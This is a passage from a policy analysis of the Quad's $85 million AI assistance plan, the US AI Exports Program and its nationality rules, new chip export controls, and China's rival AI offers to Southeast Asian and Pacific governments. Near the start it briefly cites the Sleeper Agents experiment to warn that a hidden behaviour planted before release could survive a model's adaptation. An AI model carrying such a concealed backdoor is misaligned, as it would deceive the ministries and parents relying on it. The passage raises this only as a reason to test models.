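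All four Quad governments would presumably accept the origin of an Indian model trained on American chips. The finished model is a file that no longer needs the chips that trained it, but the next version will depend on chips whose export Washington controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's purchases of advanced chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before it was due to take effect. CAISI's published comparisons cover Chinese and American models, so the Indian model could be accepted for its origin without anyone having tried to hijack it. It may also be useless in Tuvaluan, even if it is excellent in Hindi.

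In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. The application, the extra training and the computers for such a model can all be local, even though most of its training was done in China.

American rules are unclear on such models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that use its technology, but did not restrict private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Brand and Lambert found it unclear whether the order applies to models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's or trained on its output, such as the American company Nvidia's Nemotron models.

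Ancestry is also a confusing guide because Chinese models can have American ancestry. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, used the output of American models on a huge scale to train their own. If ancestry decided nationality, Alibaba's Qwen would be partly American. Washington would rightly reject that, because the argument from origin is about whom a government can compel today. But even under government orders, Alibaba can't change or switch off a copy that a local team has already downloaded.

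But something that Alibaba put into the model before release could survive the adaptation, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiment suggests. The local team may also be able to remove known problems. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. A donor would have to test such a retrained model itself, in the languages that parents there speak, to know whether it was safe for the ministry.

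## The US programme to export American AI

The US Department of Commerce already has a detailed nationality test for AI suppliers, which it wrote for the American AI Exports Program. The programme promotes packages of American AI technology to foreign governments and companies. It is formally separate from the Quad plan, but the two target some of the same countries, and the Quad's money could help sell the American packages.

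President Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted the world to adopt American AI, along with American standards and "governance models", and to depend less on AI from US adversaries.

American officials now call it the American SI Exports Program. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they attribute the new term to a later executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and explain that "SI" replaces "AI". The footnote in the Quad texts did not settle what the United States means by "SI", so this explanation is the best evidence that Washington also means ordinary AI.

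### What a package must contain

Companies apply as a consortium, which must offer a "full-stack" package covering every layer of an AI service. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets nationality rules for each of five layers. A "country of concern" is one on a legal list that includes China.

| Layer | Examples | Nationality rule |
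| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Normally at least 51% American content by value |
| Data | Tools to collect, clean and label data | No company that is from a country of concern or under its majority control |
| Models | Large general models or specialized ones | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
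| Security | Protection for the models, data and equipment | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for health care, farming or government offices | Same as for data |

The 51% threshold for hardware is based on manufacturing in the United States, not the supplier's nationality. It may be hard to reach because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but the department can approve packages that miss it.

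The rule on models is stricter. The department will not approve any package with an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, so the island health ministry could not get a chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen through the programme, even if it ran the model on its own machines. A consortium has to disclose Chinese hardware, but the call doesn't clearly ban it unless the supplier is a member, a subcontractor or a local partner.

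Applicants must also describe how they will protect privacy and security, and the department compares their plans with American cybersecurity standards. The department doesn't ask for evidence that the model gives correct or fair answers. The programme therefore tests origin and security. "Trusted" most likely refers to the same two things in Quad documents, though the Quad has published nothing this precise.

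### How a package reaches a buyer

The call describes most of the route from an application to a sale:

1. An American company, the "anchor member", assembles a consortium and submits its proposal. The largest supplier in each layer has to be a member.
2. The department checks within 14 business days that the proposal is complete, and aims to decide within another 60 days.
3. The Secretary of Commerce consults the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office, then decides whether the package serves the national interest. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages.
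4. American officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers as a "menu".
5. A buyer negotiates with the consortium and can take only the layers it needs.
6. The companies apply for any export licences or government loans that the deal requires. They can get priority, but no promise of approval.

A consortium doesn't need a buyer when it applies. Its case is stronger if it picks a market where American support could lead buyers to choose American technology over that of a country of concern. A Pacific government considering a Chinese cloud service would therefore be an attractive target, even if the sale were small.

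Trump's order didn't provide any new money. He told existing agencies to use the tools they already have, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The laws cited in the order correspond to three of them:

- The Export-Import Bank can lend to a foreign buyer or guarantee a bank's loan.
- The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project, share its financing, guarantee credit, or insure investors against political risks such as a government seizing a data centre.
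- USTDA, which paid for the early studies in Palau, can fund technical assistance and feasibility studies.

The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, chairs the group that coordinates these tools. He also represented the United States at the Quad meeting in Atlanta.

### The programme in late 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. Officials worried that they had too few staff for the government's growing commercial work abroad.

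On 16 November, almost two months late, the department named the first 33 packages it had approved. Under its own timetable, it should have answered even complete proposals submitted on the last day by late September. The 33 packages have only 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, because some companies lead several consortia, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

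*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages. Salesforce, a business software company, offers data management tools, its cloud system on American infrastructure, and AI agents that run on its own models or other companies'. A health ministry could probably build a vaccination chatbot with this, but it would have to accept Salesforce's platform along with the model.

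The department set 30 November as the date to open a second route, for consortia that form around a particular deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This suits small countries better, since a ministry that wants one application has little use for complete systems.

Approval does not mean that any of the 33 packages has been sold, and reports of the announcement give no total value for them. The clearest sign of buyers came from Trump's trip to Manila. *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026) cites the White House as saying that the programme will supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia, and that Brunei will get a $1 billion data centre. The Brunei project alone would cost almost 12 times the Quad's $85 million.

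AI was a fairly small part of what Trump announced on the trip. CNA's *Trump unveils US$17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026) reports that $12 billion of the total was for 20 Boeing aircraft for Philippine Airlines.

It's hard to know how many such deals the government causes. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The government usually measures its success by the value of the deals it has supported. In October, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited official advocacy with $383 billion of deals across all industries since January 2025, but that figure probably includes some sales that American companies would have won without help.

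### The chip export rules

On the day it announced the packages, the department also made some of the hardware harder to sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security, its export control agency, issued a rule on advanced AI chips that was due to take effect on 19 November. Two parts of it matter for the region:

- Exporters need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Chips for a company whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the company meets reporting requirements.
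- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will sell large amounts of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence, which means until about 17 February 2027.

The department justified the country list by the risk that someone will divert the chips to places where American law forbids them. There are grounds for concern, since *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have ended up in China.

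Whatever its purpose, the rule helps American cloud companies. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre with Nvidia chips now has to wait for a licence, while Microsoft could build one in Malaysia without a licence. A Malaysian ministry that needs computing power quickly would have a good reason to rent it from Microsoft.

Singapore's place on the list is awkward because the United States evidently also treats it as a trusted partner. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and on 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The next day, the department put it among the countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

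The five do not include India, Japan, Australia or the Pacific island states, so the rule shouldn't stop a donor from giving an island ministry a few servers. But the Secretary of Commerce can add countries later, and the department has threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States.

### Could the assistance pay for American products?

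The documents don't connect the export programme to the Quad plan, so any link has to be inferred from what the two have in common. Jha's detailed report from Atlanta doesn't mention the programme, and the call for proposals doesn't mention the Quad.

They share some tools. Trump's order offers approved packages support that includes technical assistance and feasibility studies, and the Quad's ministers promised "technical and financial assistance". USTDA could, for instance, spend $500,000 on a study of a government cloud for Samoa. Washington could count the study towards the $85 million, and an approved consortium could then use it to prepare a bid. The published texts do not rule this out, but there is no evidence that anyone has planned it.

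The assistance could buy only a limited amount directly. If the American share were a quarter of the total, it would be about $21 million, or roughly 2% of the cost of the Brunei data centre. In a very small country, the same money could pay for a lot, since Palau's whole mobile network cost the Quad about $20 million.

Some of the money will probably reach American companies even if nobody intends it, because they dominate the cloud business in much of the region. A Japanese or Australian aid project that needs computing power may well rent it from one of them.

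International aid rules would only partly restrict a deliberate subsidy. The United States, Japan and Australia have accepted OECD recommendations against tied aid (aid that must be spent on the donor's goods) for the poorest countries, which include Tuvalu and Kiribati. But the recommendations let each donor decide whether to tie technical assistance, and India isn't an OECD member. Its government-backed credit lines usually require the borrower to buy about three quarters of the goods and services from India.

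Export credit is the more obvious way to finance sales. The four countries' export credit agencies are due to meet in Tokyo on 18 November, which could make it easier to combine credit from more than one of them. For example, an island state might want a $30 million government cloud with American servers, Japanese network equipment and Indian software. Each agency normally backs only its own country's exports, so the buyer might have to arrange three loans. The agencies could instead agree that one of them lends the whole amount and the others cover part of the risk.

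That would be useful to a small finance ministry, but the announcement of the meeting didn't mention AI, so the agencies could equally have planned to discuss mines or ports.

The first Quad Business Leaders' Forum, which the leaders expect in early 2027, could also connect the two efforts. According to Jha, the forum is supposed to promote deals in "key sectors" and strengthen commercial ties between the four countries. Approved consortia can ask American officials to present their packages at events, and this one would suit them well because it would bring together executives and ministers from Quad countries. But the forum is for the four members' businesses, so consortia are unlikely to meet officials from, for example, Tuvalu's health ministry unless the organizers invite governments from outside the Quad.

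### Training and advice that prepare buyers

There is stronger evidence for a less direct link, in which the assistance makes countries readier to buy American AI. Under Trump's order, the Secretary of State must help partner countries develop "pro-innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments" that suit American AI systems, and coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives on AI deployment. The Quad SI Accelerator, which is meant to support deployment and technical assistance, closely fits that last description.

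The order shows what the State Department is supposed to do with schemes like this one, but it was issued 15 months before the announcement in Atlanta and doesn't show that the department has designed the Accelerator for that purpose.

Preparation of this kind might go as follows for the island health ministry. An adviser paid with Quad money helps the government write its rules on health data and recommends letting ministries store the data abroad. Officials attend a course on cloud services, with exercises on an American company's system. The adviser then helps write the requirements for a national cloud and includes security certificates that the large American companies already have. Nobody has told the ministry what to buy, but when the government invites bids a year later, an American consortium is in a strong position.

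Every step could also be good advice. A country with 10,000 people may be safer with a well-run data centre in Sydney than with a server in the ministry's basement, and asking for security certificates is sensible. But an adviser from a seller's country has a reason not to mention that the ministry could run an open-weight model itself or write a contract that lets it change suppliers.

The companies also have an incentive to help with this preparation. A consortium may include workforce training in its package, and it can ask for technical assistance as part of its federal support. So a ministry could receive much the same course from both an aid agency and a company that hopes to sell to it.

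Palau offers some evidence of how far such advice can steer a purchase. Nokia, a European company, won the main parts of the network even though American money supported the planning and an American adviser worked on the tender. The clearest losers were Chinese suppliers.

The documents support this link better than the other possible ones, at least for the American part of the money. The most useful new evidence would be the advisers' job descriptions. If the advisers had to compare suppliers from several countries and publish their reasoning, the assistance would be closer to ordinary aid than to sales promotion.

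### A shared aim

The easiest link to establish between the two efforts is their similar political aim. In Manila, Trump explained the Quad money by saying he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", according to Bloomberg's *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026). The exports programme exists partly to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of the programme, said he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values".

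Trump spoke in Manila of several nations, whereas Kimmitt mentioned only America. The difference matters to the other three Quad members because a Japanese network or an Indian model would serve the aim Trump described but do little for Kimmitt's.

A common aim is also weak evidence that the two programmes share funding, because governments often pursue the same aim through programmes that exchange no money or documents. If the aim is their only link, the Quad plan could turn out to be an ordinary set of training projects that American officials describe in terms of competition.

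### Indian, Japanese and Australian alternatives

No Quad text limits trusted AI to American products, and it would be surprising if Australia, India and Japan had agreed to such a limit. The ministers accepted a Finnish supplier in Palau, so Indian, Japanese and Australian products should qualify under the Quad plan too.

The American programme also has room for them, but in supporting roles. Only an American company can lead a consortium. Companies from the other three countries can supply data tools, security or applications for any market, and they can provide some of the hardware. Models are harder:

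- A closed Indian model can be part of a package for India, if the Secretary of Commerce makes an exception for it as a "National Champion Enterprise". It can't be part of a package for Fiji.
- An open-weight Indian model can be part of a package for Fiji if an American company installs, secures and supports it.

The Indian government could thus consider an Indian model trusted AI while the model remained ineligible for the American programme. If the US applied the programme's rules to its share of the $85 million, a ministry in Fiji might get funding for the model from another Quad donor but not from the US.

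The three governments' gains mostly have to be inferred. Japan has the most to sell, since companies such as NEC and Fujitsu make network equipment and have struggled to compete with Huawei on price. India has large software companies that could build and maintain applications cheaply, and models for languages that American developers have neglected. In Manila, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of providing "trusted solutions" for the region, which suggests he sees India as a supplier.

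Australia makes few AI products that a Pacific ministry would buy. It probably cares more about who runs its neighbours' networks and data centres than about selling its own AI, and an American supplier suits it almost as well as an Australian one. It could also benefit if Pacific governments rented computing capacity in Sydney.

All three also have a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, which controls the export of the chips they need. None of them is on the November list, although nothing suggests that contributing to the Quad plan kept them off it.

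The benefits are easy to overstate. Prokerala's report on the 33 consortia emphasized that Indian Americans run Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, but these are American companies, and their sales in the Pacific would count as American exports.

### Trump's remarks of 20 November

Trump's remarks three days after the Manila summit made it harder to see the Quad plan as a channel for American exports. He said in Washington that American participation in the Accelerator would be limited and that he wanted the technology developed in the United States. He also threatened a substantial tax on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Prokerala's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026).

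He gave no details of the limits. He described the Accelerator as a way for the four countries "to develop superintelligence", whereas the leaders' joint text is about access, deployment and technical assistance. If he thinks of the Accelerator as joint research, he may want to limit what the United States shares in that research, so the limits may not affect the assistance or the American contribution to the $85 million. But officials may find it harder to get money for a scheme that the president misunderstands or dislikes.

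The tax would conflict more directly with the export programme. Packages must include hardware and infrastructure, and consortia must explain who will build, own and operate the infrastructure. For many buyers, the natural choice is an American company with a data centre in or near their country. A tax on building that data centre would raise the price of the package American diplomats are trying to sell.

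Trump gave no tax rate and admitted he hadn't yet discussed the idea with his staff. He cited a proposed data centre in Finland as an example, but was mainly urging companies to build in American states that want data centres. Companies might also avoid such a tax by leasing space in buildings built by others, as they often do already.

The Commerce Department still agreed on 23 November to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 of them are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, the kind of project Trump had threatened to tax three days earlier. The department didn't mention a tax. For now, Trump's threat looks like a remark rather than a policy, which makes it a poor basis for predicting what American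 companies will do in the Indo-Pacific.

The cloud agreements with the Philippines and Malaysia have advanced a little further. Trump said both countries had agreed to use American technology and services for their cloud infrastructure, and the White House has attributed the projects to the export programme. On 18 November it published a fact sheet on the results of the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (The White House, 2026).

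After agreeing to use American technology, each government must still choose a company, settle a price and sign a contract. The Philippine agreement warrants some caution because other announcements from the same visit went further than the signed documents. Trump hailed a "landmark" trade deal, but Manila said that nobody had signed anything and described it as an understanding on economic cooperation, according to Outlook India's *Trump Philippines Trade Deal* (2026). Docot's *Marcos* (2026) reported that the two presidents also didn't sign a proposed Pax Silica framework. Both were separate from the cloud agreement, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

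Because Malaysia is on the chip list, a Malaysian company running the government's cloud would need an American licence for its advanced chips, though approved consortia can get a faster review. An American company running it would not need that licence, but any new data centre would be the sort of overseas project that Trump has threatened to tax. Prokerala found no indication that he meant the tax to apply to these agreements.

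## China's offer and the choices of governments in the region

China also offers AI help, including free models and training places, to the countries that might receive Quad money. Several have accepted some of it while also buying American technology, and most of these governments already deal with both sides.

### China's offer, layer by layer

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes and set up centres for applying AI with ASEAN and five other groupings (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). In the same period, it would also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system that could be useful on islands exposed to cyclones.

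The two offers are hard to compare, except roughly on training, because Xi gave quantities and a period without a sum of money, and the Quad's ministers gave only a sum. China's 5,000 training places, shared equally among about 130 developing countries, would come to about 38 each over five years. At $2,600 a place, the price of the American cable training, the Quad's $85 million would pay for more than 32,000. The Quad could easily outdo this part of China's offer, though a "place" could mean anything from a two-day seminar to a semester.

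China also holds workshops for foreign officials. One anonymous Asian diplomat told Reuters, without citing figures, that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with this kind of help, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Chinese companies supply most of the technology itself:

| Layer | What China offers | Could the Quad's $85 million compete? |
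| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Huawei's Ascend chips | Hardly, because the sum is too small |
| Data centres and cloud | Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent clouds, with sites in Southeast Asia | Only for small jobs, with cloud credits or a few servers |
| Networks | Huawei and ZTE equipment, sometimes with Chinese state loans | In very small countries, as in Palau |
| Models | Free open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi | Not on price, but it could pay for testing and local languages |
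| Applications and skills | Weather warnings, seminars and the planned ASEAN centre | Yes |

The models are probably the most attractive part of China's offer. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) describes Chinese open models as often more affordable than American ones, which is consistent with CAISI's cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The quality of Chinese models is less of an obstacle to their adoption than it was. Stanford University's 2026 AI report put Anthropic's leading model 2.7 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek's in March, according to Nikkei Asia's *Xi dabbles in “AI diplomacy” at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026). CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro is eight months behind makes the gap look larger. Neither gap would matter much for answering questions about vaccination dates.

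There are no reliable 2026 figures for how many governments in the region use Chinese models, partly because anyone can download one and run it without telling the developer. The closest substitute is a global estimate by researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face that new Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. A download for a brief trial counts the same as one for daily use by a ministry, so the estimate doesn't show how widely governments use these models.

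Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that the popularity of these models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Downloading a model wouldn't by itself make a ministry dependent, but the ministry would become more so if it also rented a Chinese cloud, trained its staff on Chinese tools and waited for the next Chinese version.

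China's offer is weakest in chips. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei exhibited its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links thousands of AI chips (Fortune, 2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's chip makers are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, since he was defending American export controls. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

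China helps its companies find customers, much as Washington does with its approved packages. China Daily's *Chinese AI firms ramp up expansion into ASEAN* describes a service hub linked to Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district that helps AI companies identify buyers abroad. According to ASEAN, its officials also discussed a partnership with Huawei during a 2025 AI summit in Malaysia.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

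China proposed an international AI body in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 it signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 28 other countries. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO's aim is international cooperation and governance on AI, and its headquarters are in Shanghai. The ministry's summary mentions no duty to buy Chinese products.

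Five ASEAN members signed that day: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made seven of ASEAN's 11 members. No Pacific island state was among the countries named as signatories by then.

Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to create technology governance bodies had little success, and she wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in this one. Vietnam's membership makes WAICO look less limited to countries friendly with Beijing, because Vietnam has territorial disputes with China.

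Joining WAICO does not seem to require taking sides. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists Kazakhstan as a member of both WAICO and Pax Silica. Russia's deputy prime minister said he hoped to use WAICO to promote Russian AI, so China won't be the only member seeking customers there.

Before Cambodia signed, a commentary from CamTech (2025), a Cambodian university, advised ASEAN to "engage selectively" with WAICO, accept Chinese help with skills, and keep talking to Western institutions to avoid relying too much on any one framework. Most of the region's governments seem to be doing something similar.

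### Malaysia's sovereign cloud

Malaysia's government wants both American help and protection from American law in the same AI project. Its 2026 budget included RM2 billion ($486 million) for a sovereign AI cloud, or state-controlled computing for AI. The government wants to keep classified information and personal data from being exposed to foreign laws, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026). On 18 November, Washington offered $50 million towards the project, about a tenth of the budgeted cost.

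The two governments describe the American role differently. Stan reported that the White House announced an American consortium will build the cloud. Malaysia's communications regulator mentioned only "potential participation" by American companies and said that Malaysia would decide the design, the purchasing and the operating arrangements.

The regulator also said the data would stay in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". The American CLOUD Act uses almost the same phrase for the data that an American provider must hand over when ordered, so the regulator probably chose these words with that law in mind. Malaysia could reduce its exposure to such orders by running the cloud itself and keeping the encryption keys.

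The $50 million for Malaysia may also reduce the Quad money left for other countries. The United States signalled its "intention" to provide the sum as financing, along with technical assistance and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The Quad's ministers had described their own offer in much the same terms in Atlanta less than three weeks earlier. No published text links the two offers, but if Washington counted the money for Malaysia towards the $85 million, about $35 million would remain for the rest of the Indo-Pacific.

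Malaysia also has ties to China. It is a founding member of WAICO, and the company that runs its second 5G network chose Huawei and ZTE equipment. It has been more careful with AI chips. In May 2025, days after Washington's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, a deputy minister announced that a Malaysian project would install 3,000 of them. Her office soon withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry described the project as private.

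Malaysia has little freedom in this layer because its data centre industry, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, depends on American chips. After Washington tightened its export rules in November, the Malaysian government told data centres to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the rules to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia and to affect Malaysia especially (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

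Malaysia has the option of a local model, ILMU, which the Malaysian conglomerate YTL launched in 2025 for Malay and other languages spoken in the country.

### Singapore and Indonesia

Singapore helped found Pax Silica and has an invitation to join WAICO. In September its digital ministry told parliament that it was still considering the invitation and that ASEAN had no common position on either group. It called one-to-one comparisons of such initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner (MDDI, 2026).

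Singapore's AI programme has built versions of its SEA-LION language model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as well as on Alibaba's Qwen. It can switch to another base model when a better one appears and keep the local language data it has collected.

Singapore's main complaint in November was about Washington's new chip rules. The government said it was studying them and looking for ways to secure "trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It also called Singapore a "trusted international business hub". Here "trusted" describes a buyer asking to keep its access, whereas the Quad uses the word for technology that donors approve of.

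Indonesia joined WAICO at the start, before its own AI regulations had taken effect, as Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* noted. Deputy minister Angga Raka Prabowo cited "equitable technology transfer" as one attraction. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, which Indonesia hasn't joined.

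Indonesian companies mix suppliers even more freely. In 2024, the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian languages. The early versions used the American models Llama and Gemma. The same year, GoTo agreed to move services to Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds. These were commercial decisions, so they are better evidence of what is available in Indonesia than of what its government wants.

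### Solomon Islands' towers and cable

Networks still matter more than AI models in much of the Pacific. In 2022 the government of Solomon Islands agreed to borrow about $66 million from the Export-Import Bank of China so that Huawei could build 161 mobile towers. The government wanted to connect rural areas and have part of the network ready for the Pacific Games in 2023. The loan runs for 20 years at 1% interest, a lower rate than Palau pays on the Australian loans for its cable.

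That one loan is more than three quarters of what the Quad has announced for AI in the whole region.

Solomon Islands had planned to buy an undersea cable from a Huawei company, but Australia objected on security grounds and paid for most of a replacement, which has linked the country to Sydney since 2019. A message from a village can now travel through a Chinese tower and then an Australian-funded cable. If the Quad required every layer to be trusted, it would struggle to fund even a vaccination chatbot there, though encryption could keep parents' questions private in transit.

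Papua New Guinea's experience shows the risks of cheap finance. Huawei built a government data centre there with a Chinese loan of about $53 million. A 2020 report commissioned by Australia found that the centre had outdated firewalls and weak encryption, and that the government hadn't set aside enough money for upkeep. Australia had its own reasons to publicize security flaws in a Huawei project, but a small ministry would have the same trouble maintaining servers donated by the Quad.

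### How far "American or Chinese" describes the choice

The phrase fits advanced AI chips fairly well, because Washington controls the sale of the best ones and discourages buyers from using Huawei's. It also partly fits the large models that local developers build on, because AI technology is concentrated in the United States and China, as OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* points out.

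For some layers of AI technology, it is misleading to describe the choice as one between China and the United States. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia all have local models, and Palau bought its network from a Finnish company. A country can also work with both powers within months. Brunei signed the WAICO agreement in July, and by November its national network company planned to give the contract for its new data centre to the American firm Vertiv, according to AsiaOne's *Trump unveils $22b of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026).

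The Philippines comes closest to choosing one side. It belongs to Pax Silica and isn't among the known WAICO signatories. In November its defence department announced a $37 million contract with an American company for AI-enabled mission support and committed to a $63 million project with American providers to modernize its cloud computing. Yet Philippine phone companies have used Huawei equipment for years.

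Governments that want sovereign AI seem to care most about being able to change suppliers later. A Malaysian official who fears American court orders won't feel much safer with data under Chinese intelligence law. The Quad might help such a buyer most by offering a contract that makes switching easy, or a local team that can run models from several countries.

### Is the plan aimed at China?

In Atlanta, the Quad's ministers complained of economic coercion, arbitrary export restrictions and policies that cause overcapacity, but did not name China. When Reuters asked whether they meant China, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition", but added that the behaviour was "coming repetitively from one country". *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (Deng and Chu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global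 Times, reports both remarks. Many newspapers quoted only the denial, but the second remark makes it fairly clear that the ministers meant China.

Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the paper that Washington defends its own export controls as national security and calls China's controls coercion. Xin Qiang of Fudan University made a similar point about American subsidies for chip factories.

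The experts' criticism has merit, especially given the new chip export rules Washington issued two weeks later. American officials would reply that their rules are meant to keep military technology from a rival, while Beijing uses minerals to punish countries in unrelated disputes. That difference is real, but it may not matter to a Malaysian data centre company that loses business to Microsoft. The experts were mainly discussing minerals and chips, however, so their criticism has little bearing on aid for AI.

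Independent observers mostly see competition with China in the Quad's overall work. Jacob (2026), in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, read the Atlanta statement as an effort to address China's growing economic and strategic influence. Sameer Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said before the Manila summit that Washington still valued the group as a way "to compete against Chinese influence and power", according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry*. Trump's wish for countries with shared values to dominate AI is the most direct evidence linking the AI plan itself to this competition.

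The other three leaders used milder language. In the same report, Australia's Anthony Albanese spoke about the four countries' economic futures, and Japan's Sanae Takaichi spoke about peace and stability. Chen argued that Australia has worked hard to repair its trade with China and that India prefers to keep its distance from American strategy. He has an interest in stressing such divisions, but both points fit how the two governments have behaved.

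Competing with China is therefore very likely part of the purpose for Washington, and to a lesser degree for the other Quad members. The help can still be useful. Palau got a mobile network partly because the Quad wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out, and China's training places are also meant to win friends. But competing donors may pay for whatever keeps a rival out, even when the recipient has more urgent needs.

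Public reactions from likely recipients are hard to find, probably because the Quad hasn't said who the recipients will be. Prime Ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand spoke at the Shanghai conference, and China's foreign ministry reported that the visiting leaders praised China's help for developing countries. That praise may not reflect their full views, since guests rarely criticize their host. Thailand was not among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement in July.

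Some of China's appeal comes from doubts about the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Nikkei Asia that Beijing saw uncertainty over American export controls on Anthropic's Claude models as a chance to present itself as the more stable partner. China has also considered restricting its best models, so a cautious government would want a fallback for both countries' models.

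### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Two days after the Manila summit, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He said afterwards that they had agreed to work together on AI safeguards, but gave no details, according to Prokerala.

Bessent gave the fullest account the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These limits differ, because an AI system that picks a target for a single drone makes a military decision, but few officers would call one drone strike a major action. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

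It builds on two earlier agreements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", so Washington was promoting the term a month before it appeared in the Quad's text.

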